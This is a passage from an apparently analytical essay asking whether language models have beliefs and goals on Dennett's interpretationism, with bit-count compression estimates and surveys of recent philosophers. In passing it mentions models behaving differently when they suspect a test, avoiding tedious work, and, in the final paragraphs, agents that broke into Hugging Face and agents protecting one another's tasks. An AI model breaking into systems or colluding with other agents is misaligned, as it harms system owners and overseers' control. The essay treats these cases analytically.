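Some of the other results may be less affected by models suspecting that they are being tested. Wang and colleagues point out that their models had to do the work they chose, and that it was far from obvious which choice a tester would want to see. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a much better idea of what the tester wants.

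### Has anyone measured the compression?

The studies differ in whether they compare an intentional description with something else or only show that it fits.

| Study | What the intentional description competes with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | Random choice | The assigned goal fits, more closely for some models than others |
| *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* | Habits tied to the layout of the grid | The assigned goal predicts better |
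| Mazeika and colleagues | Random choice | A ranking fits large models well |
| Wang and colleagues | Avoiding long answers | Aversion to tedium predicts better |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Direct urging in the prompt | Urging improves the work, and preferred outcomes do not |
| Hägele and colleagues | Random error, as against a consistent wrong aim | Errors become more random as models reason for longer |

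None of these tests measured the compression that Dennett's claim requires, and nobody seems to have published such a measurement for a current language model. Measuring it would require comparing the total length of an intentional description, including corrections, with that of the best rival description of the same behaviour.

The published figures allow a rough, partial estimate of how much a ranking compresses a model's choices. A list of 500 events contains 124,750 pairs, so recording one choice for each pair takes 124,750 bits. Stating a ranking of the 500 events takes log₂(500!), or about 3,770 bits. If the ranking were right 94.4 percent of the time, as Zhou and Ackerman's utilities were on average, correcting its errors would take about 38,800 more bits. The total is about a third of what recording every choice takes, so by Dennett's test the ranking is a real pattern in the choices.

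The assigned goal also allows a shorter description of the moves in the grid. Listing each move as one of four directions takes 2 bits. When the goal predicts 97 percent of moves, an efficient code needs about 0.2 bits per move where one move is best and about 1.2 bits where two are equally good.

Both estimates compare an intentional description only with the bit map. In the grid, a short program that finds the shortest path would save as many bits without mentioning wants. For the rankings, a serious alternative would be a small program that learned to score events from their wording alone. Researchers could fit this program and the intentional description to the same choices, count the bits needed to state each, and see which better predicted the model's behaviour on a task where nobody asked it to choose.

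## Do language models have beliefs and goals on this view, and which thing has them?

Philosophers who apply interpretationism to language models rely on less exact evidence than a count of bits, such as how easily they can predict a model's answers by attributing beliefs to it. Several of them find it easier to defend attributing beliefs to models than attributing goals.

### Predicting answers from beliefs

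In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac had married, and it answered Berdychiv, a town in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was that day, and where a fan called Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author married. All the answers fitted the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, and Frankish doubts that anyone could have predicted them without attributing that belief to ChatGPT. In another trial, though, ChatGPT answered that Balzac had married in Paris.

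Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that such an explanation is good when its predictions are accurate, cover many situations and are easy to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to doesn't meet this standard, because we have no independent way to tell when it will want to. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, however, we can attribute that belief to it and predict that it will say Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Attributing beliefs can help even when the model makes things up. If it invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can expect it to say Lu's office is in Cambridge.

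Lederman and Mahowald compare this explanation with one based on the model's training and internal weights, which would be far too cumbersome to use. An easier explanation to use is that the model writes what a well-informed author would write next. This makes the same prediction about Lu's office hours and still relies on beliefs, but they belong to the imagined author rather than the model.

Lederman and Mahowald's most original argument concerns names that a model invents. They consider the view that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or intentions. The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet because a causal chain connects it to someone who used the name. They think a similar account can explain how a model's new sentences have meaning, but not how its new names do. They asked GPT-4 to choose a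 historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had ever called him that.

On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something. If the model has intentions, they can easily explain how it introduced the name. Lederman and Mahowald ask whether human intentions could explain it instead. They think the name would still refer if the model had never been trained on human feedback, if its creators had built it for another purpose, or if a random process had produced the prompt. The reader's intentions remain, but they don't seem to be enough, because a reader can also find words in marks left by the wind in sand, and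 those marks don't refer to anything.

The argument depends on the judgement that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with denying this, and claim only that such cases provide some evidence of attitudes. Even if they are right, an intention that lasts for one reply is much less than a lasting goal.

### From answering questions to having a mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the much stronger conclusion that language models are full cognitive agents, without relying on interpretationism or any other theory of mind. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about it, and that anything that knows things believes them. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions require intentions, and that anything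 with intentions has goals.

Cappelen and Dever treat these steps as evidence rather than definitions, so they don't think Block's lookup table defeats their argument. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we have good reason to suspect him, even though an innocent explanation is possible. Similarly, the possibility of a mindless machine that answers questions doesn't cancel the evidence that ChatGPT has a mind.

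They defend the opening observation by pointing to how well people detect minds. They would put our success rate well above 99 percent, since we hardly ever think that a refrigerator has a mind or that a person lacks one. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with canned replies, fooled people only briefly.

This record comes from a world in which only people could hold a fluent conversation about almost anything, so it is weak evidence about the first machines that can do so too. In a note, Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry, that we may recognise something as a person and infer from this that it has a mind. They reply that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But an author has already decided that those creatures have minds, so attributing minds to them doesn't test our ability to detect minds.

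### One desire or many?

Frankish accepts that language models have millions of beliefs but thinks they have only one basic desire, which makes them "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". He compares them to a chess program, which has no use for the pleasure or companionship that people get from chess, so the simplest assumption is that it just wants to play. He argues that a language model wants to play the "chat game", in which a player receives text and must produce a reply that is cooperative by human standards. It doesn't want to inform, warn or comfort anyone, because it has no needs that doing so would satisfy.

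He also considers whether a model might only want to predict the next word. To predict anything from that desire, we would have to attribute to the model very detailed beliefs about which words follow which, and we would gain almost nothing over studying its design. Describing the model as playing the chat game is more useful because it lets us predict the content of a reply without predicting its exact words.

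We could describe people as playing the chat game too, if we looked only at what they say. Frankish attributes more desires to people because their speech is connected with much else that they do. By the same reasoning, we may need to attribute more desires to an AI agent that edits files, runs programs and buys things than to a chatbot. Dennett did not require a system to have needs of its own before attributing desires to it, and he attributed several to a chess program. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to avoid tedious work, which is another pattern that the chat game doesn't obviously predict.

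### Is it only predicting words?

A common objection is that a language model only predicts the next word, so we don't need to attribute beliefs to it. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deflating Deflationism* that this objection works only if explaining the model's behavior by word prediction competes with explaining it by beliefs, and is the better explanation.

They doubt that the explanations usually compete. We can explain a person's actions by her neurons or by her beliefs, and few people think the first explanation makes the second false. Predicting words may also require the abilities that objectors say models lack. To predict the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model may have to reason. "It predicts the next word" is also the worse explanation in one respect, because it fits any output after the fact but can't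 be used to predict which output will come.

Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for reports of conscious experience. People constantly write about what they feel, so a model trained on their writing would produce such reports whether or not it felt anything. The same caution should apply to a model's reports about what it wants, since its training may explain those too.

Another objection is that language models make strange mistakes. Some have miscounted the *r*s in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model may receive the word in pieces, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. In an old riddle, a boy's father has just died, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. Models correctly answered that the surgeon was the mother, but some gave the same answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother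 had died. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, without noticing that it was Noah's ark.

These replies show that a model can make a mistake and still have the relevant ability. But by the compression test, an excuse for the mistake is worth making only if it also predicts other failures. The excuse that the model cannot see individual letters meets this condition.

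Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may attribute beliefs and desires to language models in an undemanding sense, but should be much more cautious about consciousness. They rely partly on how readily people describe the models as having beliefs and desires. This may show what people mean by "belief", but it is weak evidence that the models have beliefs.

### Are the models stable enough?

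In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally. They are less sure that the models have stable dispositions to act, which beliefs and desires also require.

Some of their evidence comes from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers as the proposer if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers did not change, but it asked for a smaller share as the responder if it had already played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that the models can plan around other players. A system that imitates how people play after changing roles might also behave this way.

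They find coding agents more impressive. These agents divide a large task into parts, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that an agent has beliefs about the program, a desire to do what the user asked, and an intention to follow its plan.

Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: users set the agents' goals, the agents they discuss start every session with no memory of earlier ones, and training may have given them a patchwork of tendencies with no clear order of priority. The first two seem less serious than the third. An employee can want to finish a task that someone else chose, and a person with amnesia can have beliefs that last an hour. But if an agent's tendencies are a patchwork, no single set of goals will predict its behaviour well.

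Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a question may produce a very different answer. One possible reply is that every session creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the agent that plays chess with you today has no interest in the poetry another agent wrote yesterday. Another is that the model always has the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply is testable only if we can say in advance what will please a particular user. They leave the question open and ask for more research on how stable models' behaviour is.

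### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, argues that what someone believes depends only on how they would behave, what they would consciously experience and what they would infer or decide, not on how their brain is built. For example, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revulsion on seeing them, and so on. This view is close to Dennett's, but it makes conscious experience part of belief, so a machine with no experiences would be a borderline believer at best.

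Because we may not know for a long time whether any machine is conscious, Schwitzgebel proposes a second concept, written with an asterisk, which leaves experience out. A model has a starred belief if it:

- consistently states the claim when asked;
- often relies on the claim when it is relevant;
- rarely denies the claim or professes ignorance;
- draws the obvious conclusions from it;
- continues to do all this unless it gets new evidence.

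By this standard, Schwitzgebel judged that the models of March 2025 generally fell short, though they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then gave the correct sequence and concluded that the answer was cobalt. His verdict may not hold for newer models, but anyone can apply the same conditions to them. He expects people to drop the asterisk eventually. If a nursing robot goes to the drawer where it left the pills yesterday, unaware that someone has moved them, he thinks almost everyone will say it believes they are still there.

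Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, would instead treat belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other beliefs and how much emotion it carries. Human beliefs already vary in these ways. People with Capgras delusion, for example, insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but do not integrate this with their other beliefs. On Shevlin's view, a language model's beliefs may be like ours in only some respects, but they are still much richer than a chess program's, which concern only the game. This approach avoids having to answer yes or no, but someone still has to decide which dimensions matter and how much.

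In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita (2026) objects that interpretationism attributes too many mental states. For example, DeVita thinks we don't track reality when we say that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the flat. Words such as "know" and "want" suggest that machines have the same kinds of states as living things. Chalmers had proposed the term "quasi-beliefs" for states that have the explanatory role of beliefs without implying a full psychology. DeVita finds such explanations hollow and would rather use neutral diagrams, such as one in which a query leads to a store of information, which leads to an output.

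An interpretationist can answer that "want" never meant a particular kind of brain state, so using it for a machine doesn't imply that the machine has one. The diagrams alone also allow few predictions. The diagram for knowledge fits a search engine as well as a language model, and we can't use it to predict which information either will output. DeVita's neutral counterpart of desire ranks possible outputs "relative to some goal", so anyone who uses it must still specify the goal.

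### What if the model is playing a part?

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and two colleagues suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. We can then predict what it will say from the character's beliefs and desires, as we do with characters in a novel, without mistaking the chatbot for a person. They did not claim to settle whether the model has beliefs of its own. Shevlin considers a stronger view, on which the model has no mental states and merely plays a role.

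The idea explains some odd behaviour by a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, that ran a vending business in Anthropic's offices. Claudius said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. If we attribute to Claudius the belief that it had a body, we can predict some of what it said, but not anything it could do.

Shevlin's main objection is that role play normally requires an actor. A character on stage sounds angry because an actor intends to portray anger. If nothing in the model has intentions, something else must explain why the character is so predictable. The model might combine fragments of human writing, much as players of a parlour game each add a word to a story they cannot see in full. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models, whose personalities drifted. It is less plausible for current assistants, which keep a consistent manner, take in new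 information and work with other agents.

Dennett described a character with no actor behind it long before such models existed. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), he imagined a novel-writing machine whose story begins "Call me Gilbert" and reads like an autobiography. Gilbert is fictional, and the machine that created him has no self. Dennett then imagined the machine on wheels, with Gilbert's adventures matching what happened to it. If someone locked the robot in a cupboard, the story would include a plea to be let out. Dennett thought a human self was a similar kind of abstract object, a character at the centre of the story that a brain and body produce.

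So for an interpretationist, calling something role play doesn't settle whether it involves beliefs. If we can reliably predict where the robot goes by attributing beliefs to Gilbert, those beliefs meet Dennett's test. We would have reason to attribute separate beliefs to an actor playing Gilbert if doing so let us predict when the machine would drop the role, as a human actor does when the theatre catches fire.

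In his last years, Dennett wrote about chatbots mainly as a danger. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (*The Atlantic*, 2023), he argued that companies should not be allowed to make AI systems that pass for human, just as nobody may print counterfeit money. He thought that people, even experts, can hardly help taking the intentional stance towards anything that seems to talk sensibly. He did not need to deny that such systems have beliefs, because he had always held that being a person takes more than being predictable from the intentional stance, as even a chess program is.

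### Which thing has the beliefs?

A human body usually has one continuing set of beliefs, so we rarely have to ask whose beliefs we are describing. With a language model there are several candidates, and Chalmers devotes *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) to the question. Frankish denies that the believer is the model understood as an abstract design, because abstract things do not cause anything. He assumes that it is a physical copy running on a server, but allows that it might be something shorter-lived that exists during a single chat. But a server can handle many conversations at once, and a company can move one conversation between servers, so the hardware does not match what a user thinks she is talking to.

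The trained network is a better candidate, because it supplies the same general knowledge to every conversation. But if one user tells it that a meeting is on Tuesday and another says Thursday, the network seems to hold contradictory beliefs. The character may stay the same across many conversations, though an instruction at the start can replace it. A single conversation is usually more consistent, but nearly all the knowledge in it comes from the network.

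Shanahan and his colleagues gave an example in which it is hard to say what even the character has in mind. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, and a user tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. When she gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If she regenerates that last reply, it may name a different object that fits them equally well, because it had never chosen one. Dennett made a similar point about fiction, where there is no fact about a character's appearance if the story neither states nor implies one. A model that writes private notes before it answers could record its object there, and the notes would then show which one it had chosen.

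Having several candidates may seem harmless. A table has one centre of gravity and the table with a lamp on it has another, and both have definite locations. Likewise, the network and the conversation could have different beliefs, and an observer would only have to say which one she meant.

An observer who chooses which thing has the beliefs after seeing the behaviour can explain away inconsistencies. Suppose a model praises a poem in one conversation and condemns it in another. A single believer who took part in both would be inconsistent, but two believers with one conversation each would not be. If the observer could assign a new believer to every reply, she would never find an inconsistency. Haugeland held that a judgement is objective only if further findings could overturn it, and findings about different subjects don't conflict. The claim that each session is a separate agent therefore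 needs support beyond the fact that it removes the contradictions.

### Can compression choose the subject?

The compression test gives some support, because each additional believer needs a description of what it believes. Suppose a model has 1,000 conversations. In half of them the user says that a meeting is on Tuesday, and in the other half the user says it is on Thursday. The model then gives 20 yes-or-no answers per conversation that depend on the day, and 98 percent of them fit what that user said.

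| Who has the belief about the meeting? | Bits to state the beliefs | Bits to correct errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (list every answer) | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| One believer for all conversations | 1 | About 20,000 | About 20,000 |
| One believer per conversation | 1,000 | About 2,830 | About 3,830 |
| One believer per answer | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

If we assume a single believer with one fixed opinion about the day, we predict half the answers wrongly, so the description is no shorter than a list of the answers. If we assume a separate believer for each answer, we predict every answer correctly, but describing all the believers takes as long as listing the answers. Assuming one believer per conversation gives by far the shortest of the four descriptions, regardless of what the observer would like to be true.

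But the test can't always decide. Someone who also has the users' messages can use the shorter rule "it believes what the user said about the meeting". Here "it" could be the network, with beliefs that vary by conversation, or the participant in each conversation. We can also say that the network believes Paris is the capital of France, or that every participant does. These two statements are almost equally long and predict the same answers. They differ on whether there is one believer or a thousand, which could matter a great deal for working out how many beings an action might harm.

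Evidence that the conversations affected one another could break the tie. If what the model learned in one conversation changed what it did in the next, we could predict more by assuming one believer that lasted through both than by assuming two separate ones. If agents running on the same network gave up their own tasks to protect one another's, a shared goal might be the shortest explanation.

A group could also have a goal that does not match its members' motives. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face differed in their main motives. "The group wants to get in" would be indispensable to a description of the attack if it let us predict, for example, that other agents would take over when one failed. We would still need the separate motives to predict what each agent looked for once inside.
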